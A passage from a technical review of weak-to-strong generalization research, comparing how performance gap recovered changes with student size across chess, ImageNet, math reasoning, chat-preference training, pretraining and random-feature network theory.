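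With filtering, the chain's advantage grew from 1.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter student to 4.1 for the largest. Some of that advantage comes from a better final supervisor. Qwen3-14B scored 46.1% when it trained in a single step on filtered labels from an 8-billion-parameter supervisor. That was two points more than with the smallest supervisor and two points less than at the end of the chain.

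## Image recognition, written reasoning and pretraining

In the chess, language and reward experiments, every student was a language model that gave a single short answer or score. Other researchers have varied the student in image recognition, step-by-step mathematics, the training of chat assistants, and pretraining. Only some of these experiments held the supervisor fixed.

### Images: a better student with lower recovery

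Burns and colleagues repeated their experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were a ResNet-50, an older type of image network, and a ViT-B/8, which uses the transformer design common in language models. Both students were pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels.

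The researchers left both students unchanged and trained a linear probe on each one's activations, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images. They tested the probes on another 10,000 images. AlexNet scored 56.6%.

| Student | Score after weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 / 7.1 = 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 / 18.3 = 42% |

The ViT student is 3.5 points more accurate than the ResNet student, but its ceiling is 11.2 points higher. The gain in accuracy was only 31% of the gain in the ceiling, so PGR fell even though the student improved.

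This is a classification task, like the language tasks on which PGR rose, so classification alone doesn't make recovery rise. Probes are also unlikely to explain the difference, since the language trends looked similar with them. But choosing among this task's 1,000 categories is quite different from answering the yes-or-no questions in the language tasks.

The experiment also avoids a weakness of the language tasks, whose questions and answers may have appeared in the pretraining text. The DINO models were pretrained without category labels and still outperformed their supervisor.

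Two students provide little evidence of a trend, especially when their architectures differ. The researchers also trained the ResNet probe for 20 passes through the data and the ViT probe for five. The comparison doesn't really test size either, because AlexNet is the weaker model only in accuracy. It has about 60 million parameters, more than twice as many as ResNet-50. Each score, measured on 10,000 images, has a standard error of about half a point, equivalent to 7 points of PGR for the ResNet student and almost 3 for the ViT student. The 16-point difference between the students is larger than these errors, but not by a wide margin.

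In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) kept the DINO ViT student and widened the gap by weakening the AlexNet supervisor, retraining its last layer for different numbers of steps. PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. This doesn't imply that PGR would fall with larger students, since on the language tasks it fell with weaker supervisors but rose with larger students.

### Written solutions to mathematics problems

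A supervisor can also provide whole worked solutions. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) finetuned three Qwen2.5 students on solutions written by smaller Qwen2.5 models that had already learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. The students were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised in mathematics, and the general 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

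The ceiling was the same student after reinforcement learning with correct answers. The researchers call their measure "reasoning gap recovered", but the formula is the same as for PGR.

The main comparison pairs larger students with larger supervisors. The 7B student learns from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the 14B student from 1.5 and 7 billion, and the 32B student from 7 and 14 billion. Any trend across these pairs could therefore come from the supervisors rather than the size of the student. Only two sets of runs keep the supervisor the same. In one, the 1.5B model supervises all three students, and in the other, the 7B model supervises the larger two.

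With the 1.5B supervisor, the students recovered on average 75%, 52% and 52% of the gap on four mathematics tests, from smallest to largest. The supervisor averaged 32.1% on those tests. The 7B student reached 49.0% with a ceiling of 54.6%, while the 14B student reached only 45.8% although its ceiling was 58.3%. The drop from 75% to 52% probably has little to do with size, and the obvious explanation is the 7B student's extra mathematical pretraining.

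The remaining two students, 14B and 32B, come from the same general series. Their recovery is about the same on the mathematics tests, but the 32B model's ceiling there is about four points higher, which implies that it also ended up more accurate than the 14B model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, recovery rose from 28% for the 14B model to 40% for the 32B model.

With the 7B supervisor, the published averages over all five tests are 53% for the 14B student and 81% for the 32B student. The 14B average is misleading because of one test, the AMC, which has only 40 questions. The supervisor scored 65.0% on it and the 14B student 57.5%, while the student's ceiling was 60.0%. The student did worse than both, but the formula gives 150% because the ceiling is below the supervisor's score.

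Averaging the accuracies first avoids this. Across the five tests, the supervisor averages 50.5%, the 14B student 49.9% and the 14B student's ceiling 54.7%, which gives a PGR of −14%. The 32B student still did better, so the rise may be real. But the gap between the supervisor and the 14B student's ceiling is only about four points, which is too narrow for a firm conclusion.

Another problem is that the ceiling comes from reinforcement learning, while the students learn by imitation, so some of the shortfall could be due to imitation itself rather than the supervisor's mistakes. When Yuan and colleagues finetuned the 14B model on LIMO, a collection of high-quality solutions, it averaged 50.8% on the mathematics tests, compared with 58.3% after reinforcement learning. The 7B student averaged 45.7% when finetuned on LIMO, lower than the 49.0% it reached with the 1.5B supervisor's solutions.

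The students also may not have learned much mathematics from their supervisors. When the researchers trained the 7B student only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, its average over the five tests still rose from 30.7% to 43.8%, close to the 45.6% it reached with all the solutions. The same student reached only 67.2% on the MATH test with a 32B supervisor that had not been through reinforcement learning, compared with 71.2% with the 1.5B supervisor.

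The students seem to have learned mainly to work through a problem at length, which they could learn from flawed solutions. If so, a larger student's recovery depends less on how well it recognizes errors than on how much ability working at length brings out. The chess results for Qwen3 are similar, in that the largest student came close to its ceiling even though about 93% of its labels were wrong.

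Yuan and colleagues' best-known figure is a 94% recovery by the 7B student on the MATH test, after they removed every solution with a wrong answer. This filtering requires knowing the correct answers. Without it, recovery on the same test was 58%.

### Training chat assistants

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) covers a task closer to the original purpose of weak-to-strong research, training an assistant to give responses that people like. The small model has two versions, one from before and one from after training on preferences. The method has three steps:

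1. The small model writes responses, favouring words that became more probable through its preference training.
2. The large model finetunes on those responses.
3. The large model then learns to prefer them to responses of its own.

The score is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 judges the model's response better than one from a fixed reference model. It is averaged over two sets of prompts, with and without corrections for length or style.

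The experiments on model size use supervisors and students with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The paper concludes that students gain more when the gap between supervisor and student is smaller, since a 7B student improved more with a 7B supervisor than with a 1.5B one. It also concludes that larger students gain more, since a 7B student with a 3B supervisor improved more than a 3B student with a 1.5B supervisor.

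The first comparison keeps the student and changes the supervisor, and the second changes both, so neither varies only the student's size. With a fixed supervisor, a larger student also means a wider gap, so the two conclusions imply opposite results. Comparing 3B and 7B students that both learn from the 1.5B model would show which effect is stronger.

The results for plain finetuning are less encouraging than those for the full method. In the main experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters supervised one with 7 billion:

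| Training of the 7B student | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2 |
| Finetuning on responses from the original 3B model | 23.4 |
| Finetuning on responses from the preference-trained 3B model | 35.9 |
| Full contrastive method | 52.7 |

The original 3B model scores 22.8%, so finetuning on its responses brought the larger model down almost to the same level. A Llama 8B student also got worse, dropping from 26.5% to 14.1%, below its 3B supervisor. In both cases, the student imitated its supervisor's weaknesses. This may be partly because writing a whole response leaves much more to imitate than choosing one of two answers.

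### Pretraining with a smaller supervisor

In all the experiments so far, the student had finished pretraining before it was trained on weak labels. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) uses weak supervision during pretraining, when the student has no abilities yet for that supervision to bring out.

Besides the next word of the real text, the student had a second target, the probabilities that an already trained supervisor gave to every possible next word. The student minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

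L = (1 − α) · L(real text) + α · L(supervisor's probabilities)

With α at 0, this is ordinary pretraining, and with α at 1, the student learns only from the supervisor. The researchers tried six values from 0.2 to 1 and reported the best one for each pair of models and each type of test. They trained models with 0.7, 1.7, 3.8 and 8 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each and used every size as both supervisor and student.

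The main measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The table shows the improvement over a student of the same size trained without a supervisor. "In-domain" means new text from the same collection as the training data, and "out-of-domain" is an average over 11 other collections, including news, computer code and court rulings. The supervisor is the same throughout each column.

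| Student | In-domain, 0.7B supervisor | In-domain, 1.7B | In-domain, 3.8B | Out-of-domain, 0.7B supervisor | Out-of-domain, 1.7B | Out-of-domain, 3.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | +0.1% | +1.8% | +2.6% | +0.5% | +3.2% | +5.4% |
| 1.7B | −0.3% | +1.0% | +3.0% | +1.6% | +3.5% | +6.1% |
| 3.8B | −1.8% | −0.3% | +1.2% | +0.3% | +2.7% | +4.7% |
| 8B | −3.2% | −1.9% | −0.6% | +1.4% | +3.4% | +4.8% |

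On in-domain text, each supervisor helped students up to its own size and harmed every larger one, with the harm growing as the student grew. With the 0.7B supervisor, the smallest student improved slightly, while the largest did 3.2% worse. This is probably because a large student learns to predict this text well by itself, so the supervisor's worse predictions reduce its performance.

The losses would probably have been smaller with less weight on the supervisor. Whenever the student was larger than its supervisor, the best α for in-domain text was 0.2, the lowest value Lu and Liu tried.

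Every student became better at predicting out-of-domain text, and the improvement shows no clear trend with student size. The 8B student improved with each of its smaller supervisors, even though it became worse at predicting text like its training data.

A supervisor can help even if it has learned no more than the student. An 8B supervisor trained on the same amount of text improved an 8B student's out-of-domain perplexity by 7.1%. This may be because a full set of probabilities keeps the student from overfitting to quirks of the training text, but Lu and Liu did not isolate the cause.

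The models also answered 15 sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. With the 0.7B supervisor, the change in accuracy went from +1.3% for the smallest student to +0.7%, +0.3% and −0.3% for the largest. These differences are small, and picking the best of six values of α slightly inflates all the results. With the 1.7B and 3.8B supervisors, there was no steady decline.

### Which results can be expressed as PGR

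The formula applies directly to the image results, because all three scores come from the same test and the student and ceiling probes differ only in the labels they were trained on. It also applies to the reasoning results if one accepts reinforcement learning as the ceiling, but the values it gives mean little where the supervisor scores close to or above that ceiling.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* has no ceiling, because it trains no student on correct or human-written responses. It measures gains from the untrained student, so they correspond to the numerator of recovery over the untrained student. The preference-trained 3B Qwen model scores 37.8% and the 7B student finetuned on its responses scores 35.9%, so PGR is negative if the missing ceiling is above 37.8%. Under the same assumption, PGR is positive with the full method, where the student scores 52.7%, but its size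 depends on the ceiling.

The pretraining results can't usefully be expressed as PGR, because the students also learned from the real text. The 8B student with the 0.7B supervisor has an in-domain perplexity of about 9.3, compared with 14.9 for the supervisor and 9.0 for an 8B model trained without one. Treating 9.0 as the ceiling would give a PGR of 95%, even though the supervisor made the student worse. The formula would fit runs with α at 1, where the student's labels all come from the supervisor. Lu and Liu tested that setting and generally found it worse than a mixture, but they report only the result for the best α when comparing student sizes.

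## Whether larger students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes

A student that copies the mistakes in its weak labels will fall short of its ceiling. Burns and colleagues looked for copying by measuring agreement, the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Agreement fell as students grew on all three tasks, so this change can't by itself explain why recovery fell on chess but rose on language tasks.

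### Agreement in the 2023 experiments

A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor is right, so any agreement above the supervisor's accuracy must come from shared mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 85% of the time, they give the same wrong answer on at least 15% of examples, which is half of the supervisor's errors.

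With naive finetuning, students' agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on every task and at every model size. So the students copied, or at least shared, some of the supervisor's errors.

Larger students agreed less with their supervisors, which was surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit its labels and training rewards it for doing so. On language tasks, the decline was clearest on examples the supervisor got wrong. It also appeared in cross-entropy, which accounts for the models' confidence. For reward modeling, the researchers likewise reported agreement separately for examples the supervisor got right and wrong, but for chess they published only the overall figure.

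Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data is limited. They cite earlier research on distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. Models in that research often failed to match the outputs even when they had enough capacity to do so.

On a task with two possible answers, though, agreeing with fewer of the supervisor's wrong answers is just another way of describing higher accuracy. If the supervisor wrongly answers "yes", a student that disagrees answers "no" and is right. So it would be circular to say that large students do better on language tasks because they agree with fewer mistakes.

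Agreement also doesn't prove copying, because a student may make the same mistake on its own. Suppose the supervisor gets 1,000 test questions wrong. The student gives the same wrong answer to 600 of them, and the ceiling model, which is the same model trained on correct labels, does so on 350. Training on correct labels would then have prevented at least 250 of the student's shared mistakes, but the other 350 may have nothing to do with the weak labels. Larger models know more, so their ceiling versions probably share fewer of the supervisor's mistakes too. Agreement could therefore fall with size even if the tendency to copy stayed the same. The published agreement curves cover only students trained on weak labels, so they can't separate the two effects.

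### When disagreement raises accuracy

Whether a student gains from disagreeing with its supervisor depends on how often it is right when it does. A simple calculation makes this precise. It doesn't come from the 2023 paper, and the numbers in the examples are invented. Let

- a be the supervisor's accuracy,
- b the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student gets wrong,
- d the share of the supervisor's wrong answers that the student departs from, and
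- r the share of those departures in which the student is right.

Then

Student accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)dr

Agreement = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)(1 − d)

The first term is the same in both lines and counts the correct answers the student keeps. With two possible answers, r is always 1, because the only alternative to a wrong answer is the right one. In chess, a student that rejects a wrong move still has to find the best of about 30 others, so r can be much lower.

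The table applies the formulas to a small and a large student on three imaginary tasks. All values are percentages.

| Student | a | b | d | r | Agreement | Student accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, small | 70 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 84 | 72 | 80 | 20 |
| Language, large | 70 | 10 | 60 | 100 | 75 | 81 | 90 | 55 |
| Chess, small | 40 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 81 | 42 | 50 | 20 |
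| Chess, large | 40 | 25 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 42 | 70 | 7 |
| Reward modeling, small | 60 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 93 | 61 | 70 | 10 |
| Reward modeling, large | 60 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 86 | 62 | 80 | 10 |

Agreement falls in all three pairs, while PGR rises in the first, falls in the second and stays level in the third.

In the language example, the supervisor gets 70 out of 100 questions right, and the large student keeps 63 of those right answers. It also departs from 18 of the supervisor's 30 wrong answers and is right every time, for a total of 81. The small student departs from only nine of the wrong answers and gets 72 questions right.

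On 100 chess puzzles, the supervisor finds 40 correct moves, and the large student copies 30 of them. The student also departs from 30 of the supervisor's 60 wrong moves but finds the correct move in only 12 of those cases, so it scores 42. It would have scored 60 if all 30 departures had been correct. At this 40% success rate, a student has to depart from an average of 2.5 wrong moves to make up for each correct move it fails to copy.

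A low r can't be the full explanation, because reward modeling also has only two possible answers, and PGR there stayed flat at about 10%. When r is 1, the student's gain over its supervisor is (1 − a)d − ab. The gain can stay small only if the student rarely departs from wrong labels or gets nearly as many correct labels wrong as it fixes wrong ones. In the table, the student's disagreement with its supervisor doubles from 7% to 14% of comparisons as the student grows. Of the seven extra disagreements per 100 comparisons, the student is right in four and wrong in three, so its accuracy barely improves.

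For a two-way task, accuracy and agreement determine both b and d. If D is the share of examples on which the models disagree and g is the student's gain, then ab = (D − g)/2 and (1 − a)d = (D + g)/2. Burns and colleagues published all the necessary curves for language and reward modeling, but no table of values. Chess adds a third unknown, r, and the overall agreement curve isn't enough to separate it from b and d.

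Having many possible moves doesn't guarantee a low r either. In the 2026 chess experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a supervisor that solved 6.9% of the puzzles trained a Qwen3-14B student that solved 38.1%. Even if the student kept all of the supervisor's correct moves, it must have solved at least 34% of the puzzles that the supervisor got wrong. So dr, and therefore r, was at least 34%. The fall in recovery in 2023 may therefore depend on how well those particular models could find a better move, as well as on the number of moves available.

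### Labels with constructed errors

Besides studying the errors of small language models, Burns and colleagues made weak labels with errors they designed, to see what happens when a student can imitate its supervisor easily or not at all.

The first experiment ran science questions from SciQ through a mid-sized model of the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. It then trained linear classifiers on only the first k numbers in each list, with k standing in for model size. Every student can therefore imitate any smaller supervisor exactly. For example, a classifier that uses 500 numbers can reproduce one that uses 300 by ignoring the other 200. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and gave hard labels to another 13,000.

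The researchers compared three kinds of label:

| Source of the labels' errors | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| A classifier with fewer numbers, which the student can imitate | Little improvement over the supervisor, and agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy |
| Correct labels flipped at random to give the same accuracy | Much more accurate than its labels |
| A classifier with 300 numbers, with random flips added | About as accurate as that classifier without the flips |

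The last result is the most informative. The student removed the random errors, which average out over many examples, but it kept the smaller classifier's errors. Those follow a pattern, which the student learns as if it were part of the task.

The researchers then constructed several sets of labels for the language datasets, each with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. They flipped labels at random in one set. In the others, they flipped the labels of the longest examples, the shortest examples, the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently correct. Recovery varied greatly between these sets even though the labels were equally accurate. A supervisor's accuracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of its student's performance.

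Students started copying errors much sooner when the errors were on the longest examples than when they came from a real weak model, presumably because length is an easy pattern to learn. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme experiment, the researchers added the weak label to every prompt as someone's opinion and asked what the model thought. The student could then agree perfectly with the supervisor by repeating that opinion. Average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002, with an uncertainty of 0.003. The confidence loss, which had brought PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks, now brought the average to only 0.046, though it still helped on several tasks.

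The models in this experiment still had their knowledge of the tasks, but they had gained an easier way to fit the labels. Greater ability therefore doesn't protect a student from copying its supervisor's mistakes if the student also gets better at predicting the supervisor. The decline in agreement in 2023 could reverse with models that can work out what their supervisor would say without being told.

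However, making imitation harder doesn't always help. When the researchers added random noise to ordinary weak labels, students matched the original labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. This fits the experiment with 300 numbers, since adding random errors doesn't remove the patterned errors already in the labels.

### Random-feature networks

Several researchers have studied weak-to-strong training in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. A random-feature network has two layers. The first turns the input into a set of features using random weights that never change, and the second learns how to combine them:

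f(x) = w₁σ(u₁·x) + w₂σ(u₂·x) + … + wₘσ(uₘ·x)

Here the u's are random, σ is a fixed function, and training adjusts only the w's. The network's size is its number of features, called the width. These networks predict a number instead of choosing an answer, and their error is the average squared difference from the correct number. A network that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that an infinitely wide student trained on unlimited weak labels can still beat its supervisor, provided that training stops early. They assume that the supervisor has trained on unlimited correct data, so its only errors come from having too few features.

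Stopping training early can keep a student from copying its supervisor's errors, because the student learns some patterns faster than others. After training for a time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of each pattern in the supervisor's answers, where λ is the learning speed for that pattern. If one pattern has a λ of 1 and another has a λ of 0.01, the student has learned 99% of the first and 5% of the second at time 5. At time 500 it has learned all of the first and 99% of the second. If the correct answer consists of fast patterns and the supervisor's errors are mostly in slow ones, stopping at time 5 leaves out most of the errors. Without early stopping, the student ends up identical to its supervisor.

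Medvedev and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with a student with 16,384 features and supervisors with 16 to 256. The student first became much better than its supervisor, then lost the advantage as training continued.

They also prove a limit on how much the student can improve. If the supervisor's error is L, the student's error is at least

¼(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))²

which is never less than ¾L². The table shows what this implies for PGR if the student would reach zero error with correct labels, with PGR calculated from errors instead of accuracies.

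| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible student error | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 91% |

The limit holds at every stopping time and for any choice of student features, so in this model, making the student larger can't indefinitely raise the recovery from a poor supervisor. A better supervisor raises the limit. Burns and colleagues found an effect in the same direction on language tasks, though accuracy on those tasks isn't directly comparable with squared error. A chain of students also has a limit, but a looser one. With a supervisor error of 0.5, no chain can reduce the error below about 0.09.

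In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) derived a formula for the student's error at every stopping time. One part of the error comes from what the student hasn't learned yet and shrinks during training, while the other comes from the supervisor's random features and grows. The best stopping time balances the two. If the correct answer combines patterns the student learns at very different speeds, no single stopping time is best for all of them, and the student may improve less than the limit allows.

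Their formula is an approximation for networks with many inputs. It closely matches their simulations, but they assume without proof that it applies to the networks they study. They also keep the student infinitely wide. They expect similar results for finite students wide enough to learn the task, but leave the details to future work. So neither analysis describes what happens as a student grows.

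### Student width and the number of weak labels

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, do vary the student's width. Their networks are linear, so σ leaves its input unchanged. Each input has p coordinates, and the correct answer depends on a small group of them that vary strongly, while the rest are background. The supervisor again has unlimited correct data but too few features. The student trains on a limited number of weak labels until it fits them as well as it can, without early stopping or regularization (a penalty or other restraint on its weights).

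If the student's width and the number of weak labels both exceed p, the student becomes an exact copy of its supervisor. It can do better only if at least one of the two is limited enough to keep it from reproducing all of the supervisor's errors. If the limit is too severe, the student can't recover the correct answer either.

One of the paper's simulations in effect holds the supervisor fixed and varies the student's size. It has 400 coordinates, 20 of which matter, a supervisor with 16 features, and a student trained on 200 weak labels. The table gives approximate ranges, calculated from the paper's formulas, for this case and for the same supervisor with 800 labels.

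| Student's features | With 200 weak labels | With 800 weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 24 | Worse than supervisor | Worse than supervisor |
| 26 to 94 | Better | Better |
| 95 to 395 | Worse | Better |
| More than 430 | Better | Identical to supervisor |

With 200 labels, the student goes from worse to better, back to worse, and then to better again as it grows. The second bad stretch includes widths near 200 features, where the student has just enough features to fit every label and its error becomes very large. With more features, many solutions fit the labels, and the training method finds the one with the smallest weights, which gives steadier predictions. The simulations followed the formulas closely except near 200 features.

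The two columns also differ for a very wide student, which beats its supervisor with 200 labels but copies it exactly with 800. The number of weak labels alone can therefore change the direction of the trend in a sweep over width. Two sweeps over different ranges of width could also disagree, even with the same supervisor and labels.

The number of labels matters even if the student is no larger than its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi show that such a student can improve on a supervisor trained on noisy data, as long as it is trained on fewer weak labels than the data has coordinates. This works only when the data vary more in some directions than in others. If they vary equally in all directions, the student loses useful information and errors in the same proportion, so it does not improve on the supervisor.

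These results depend on training without regularization. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small, and study when the student's error shrinks faster than the supervisor's as the amount of data grows. They assume that the importance of successive patterns declines regularly.

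In their analysis, the student can achieve a faster rate than its supervisor only if it is effectively simpler. This effective complexity depends on width, the number of labels and the penalty, so a strong enough penalty can keep even a very wide student simple, and the extra width then does no harm. If the supervisor's error comes mainly from fitting noise in its own training data, a student with a suitable width and penalty can always improve on the supervisor's rate. It may reach the best possible rate even when the supervisor doesn't improve at all with more data. But no student can beat the rate of a supervisor whose size and penalty are optimal.

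Wu and colleagues checked their formulas on simulated data and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They widened the supervisor and student together, so these experiments don't show the effect of a larger student alone.

In these models, a large student with plenty of labels copies its supervisor's errors unless something restrains it. This is compatible with the fall in agreement found in 2023, because those students had limited labels and went through them only a few times. The large reward models that got worse within a single pass may have been partway towards copying.

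A more basic difference is that a random-feature network has no pretraining. Widening it adds more random features, whereas a larger pretrained language model has usually learned better features and may already represent the correct answer more clearly than it represents the supervisor's errors. Random-feature networks show how width and labels can change whether recovery rises or falls, but they can't predict which will happen in a particular family of language models.

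### Distillation with large amounts of text

Language models trained from scratch offer a partial test of what happens with far more data. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students learned only from the probabilities that a supervisor assigned to each possible next word, on up to 512 billion tokens of text. The researchers measured each student's loss in predicting real text, where lower is better.

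They summarise the results in a formula of this form:

Student's loss = supervisor's loss + M · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

N is the student's size, and D is the amount of text it learns from. M depends on the supervisor's loss and on the loss the student would have reached by learning from real text. The other letters are positive constants. As N and D both grow, the last term shrinks to zero and the student's loss approaches the supervisor's.

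Busbridge and colleagues built into their equation the assumption that a large enough student always ends up as a copy of its supervisor. They chose this limit because they reasoned that an infinitely capable student should be able to model any supervisor, not because they had measured it. The equation fits their data well, with errors of about 1% or less, so the assumption is at least compatible with the models they trained.

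The formula can't be exactly right, though. Its last term is always positive, so under the formula no student could beat its supervisor, yet some did. Many of the runs also gave every student the same amount of compute, so the larger students saw less text. In those runs, differences in loss between students reflect both size and the amount of data.

Zeinalpour and Najafi think these experiments support their theory because, in their reading, a student loses its advantage when it sees too much text labelled by its supervisor. If so, the same could happen to pretrained students. The chess students in 2023 each trained on only 50,000 weak labels, so their falling agreement doesn't rule out that large students would copy more with many times that number.

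## Which task properties could explain the opposite directions

In the 2023 experiments, PGR rose with student size on language classification and fell on chess, but the tasks differed in most other respects. The table compares them with four other cases in which the student changed and the supervisor stayed the same.

| Case | Answer | Weak labels | Passes through the data | Ceiling as the student grows | PGR as the student grows |
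|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 2023 | One of two | Soft | 2, with early stopping | Rises on most datasets | Rises |
| Chess, 2023 | A written move | Hard | 5, no early stopping | Rises | Falls |
| Reward modeling, 2023 | One of two | Soft | 1, no early stopping | Curve only, no exact figures | Flat, about 10% |
| ImageNet, 2023 | One of 1,000 | Not stated | 20 (ResNet), 5 (ViT) | 63.7 to 74.9 | 58% to 42% |
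| Chess, OLMo2, 2026 | A written move | Hard | 1 | 37.7 to 54.5 | 67% to 38% |
| Chess, Qwen3, 2026 | A written move | Hard | 1 | 14.9 to 39.9 | 46% to 95% |

Language classification and chess differ in answer format, label type, number of passes and stopping rule, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. Language classification and reward modeling both have two possible answers and soft labels, yet as the student grew, PGR rose on language classification and stayed flat on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues listed why results were better on language tasks as an open question.

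The two 2026 chess rows are the most useful comparison. Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave both model families the same kind of puzzles and labels and the same amount of training, so these can't explain why PGR fell in one family and rose in the other. But most of that contrast comes from the smallest students. Among the larger ones, PGR was about level in OLMo2 and ended roughly where it began in Qwen3.

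A task property can explain the opposite trends only if it helps or harms large students more than small ones. If it lowers recovery equally at every student size, the PGR curve shifts down but keeps its direction.

### Number of answers and type of label

A student that rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is left with the right one, but in chess it still has to find the best move. Larger students reject more of their supervisor's answers, so PGR might rise with size when there are two possible answers and fall when there are many.

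The 2023 language, chess and image results fit this prediction. Reward modeling doesn't, because its PGR stayed flat even though it has two possible answers. The Qwen3 chess results don't fit either, because PGR rose even though the students wrote out moves. Label type as an explanation has the same two exceptions, because PGR didn't rise with the soft labels in reward modeling or fall with the hard labels in Qwen3 chess.

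Both studies use OpenBookQA, SciQ and Social IQa, as yes-or-no questions in 2023 and as multiple-choice questions in 2026. Comparing results on these datasets could have shown the effect of answer format on the same material, but Burns and colleagues hid the dataset names in their plots.

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) analyses how the number of answers and the label type interact. Its supervisor and student are linear classifiers that have more features than training examples and fit every training label exactly. A few "favoured" features vary more than the rest, and the correct answer depends on one of them. These features stand out more for the student than for the supervisor, which represents the student's better pretraining. The supervisor trains on n correct labels and then gives hard labels to a larger set of new examples.

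Wu and Sahai prove that, as n grows, the student's accuracy on yes-or-no questions approaches either 100% or 50%, which is no better than guessing. The result depends on whether there are enough weak labels for the quality of the student's features. Soft labels would not change which outcome occurs. In the cases of interest, the supervisor's accuracy falls to 50%.

Two of their simulations use the same kind of supervisor, with 239 features (seven favoured) and 50 correct training labels. The theory predicts that a student with 2,500 features (10 favoured) will succeed and that one with 353 features (22 favoured) will fail. The simulations agree with both predictions. The student's features can therefore determine the outcome even when the supervisor, answer format and label type stay the same.

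A hard label marks one answer as right and all the others as wrong, so with 30 equally common answers, each is right in only about one example in 30. Wu and Sahai show that this imbalance can make a student fail even when every label is correct. Labels that give a separate yes or no for each answer avoid the problem. In some cases, a student succeeds when trained on such labels from a weak supervisor but fails when trained on the same number of correct single-answer labels. Wu and Sahai think this is related to the benefit of soft labels. They expect their weak-to-strong result to extend to single-answer labels with many possible answers but have not proved it.

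*On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022) similarly finds that soft labels are most useful when there are few labels and many classes. But the labels in its simulations came from the known structure of the data, not from a weak model.

The 2023 chess study combined many possible answers with hard labels, which this work suggests is a difficult combination. Soft labels that spread the supervisor's probability over several moves might have raised recovery. Both chess studies used hard labels, so neither tested whether soft labels would have helped large students more than small ones. The existing results show that neither answer format nor label type determines the direction by itself.

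### Ability from pretraining

If weak labels mainly direct a student towards abilities it already has, PGR should rise wherever those abilities grow quickly with size. The language results fit this, since the largest models could do many of the tasks from a prompt with five examples. The chess results don't fit easily, because zero-shot accuracy also rose with size but PGR fell, and some students ended up below their zero-shot scores.

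The multiple-choice scores from Uzunoğlu and colleagues show both what students could do before training and what training added. A student that beats the supervisor before training already has a positive PGR. The table gives the PGR before training and the change after training on weak labels, both calculated for this report from the published accuracies. Some rows are off by a point because of rounding.

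| Student | PGR before training | Added by training | PGR after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0% | +91 | 91% |
| OLMo2-7B | 72% | +14 | 85% |
| OLMo2-13B | 81% | +2 | 83% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | +71 | 71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74% | +22 | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% | +23 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | +20 | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% | +19 | 97% |

In both families, every student larger than its supervisor would have had a PGR of about 70% to 80% with no training. Training added about 20 points for the larger Qwen3 students at every size. For OLMo2, the gain shrank from 14 points to 2, largely because the 13-billion-parameter student lost so much accuracy on OpenBookQA. Pretraining therefore accounts for most of the recovery on these questions, but doesn't explain the difference in direction.

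*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes how pretraining and weak labels could teach a model different parts of the same task. Its example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, so a large model may have learned it in pretraining. Vocabulary and grammar are easier to learn but specific to that language, so a weak supervisor can teach them.

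In their mathematical version, the correct answer is the sum of two functions:

y = e(x · β₁) + h(x · β₂)

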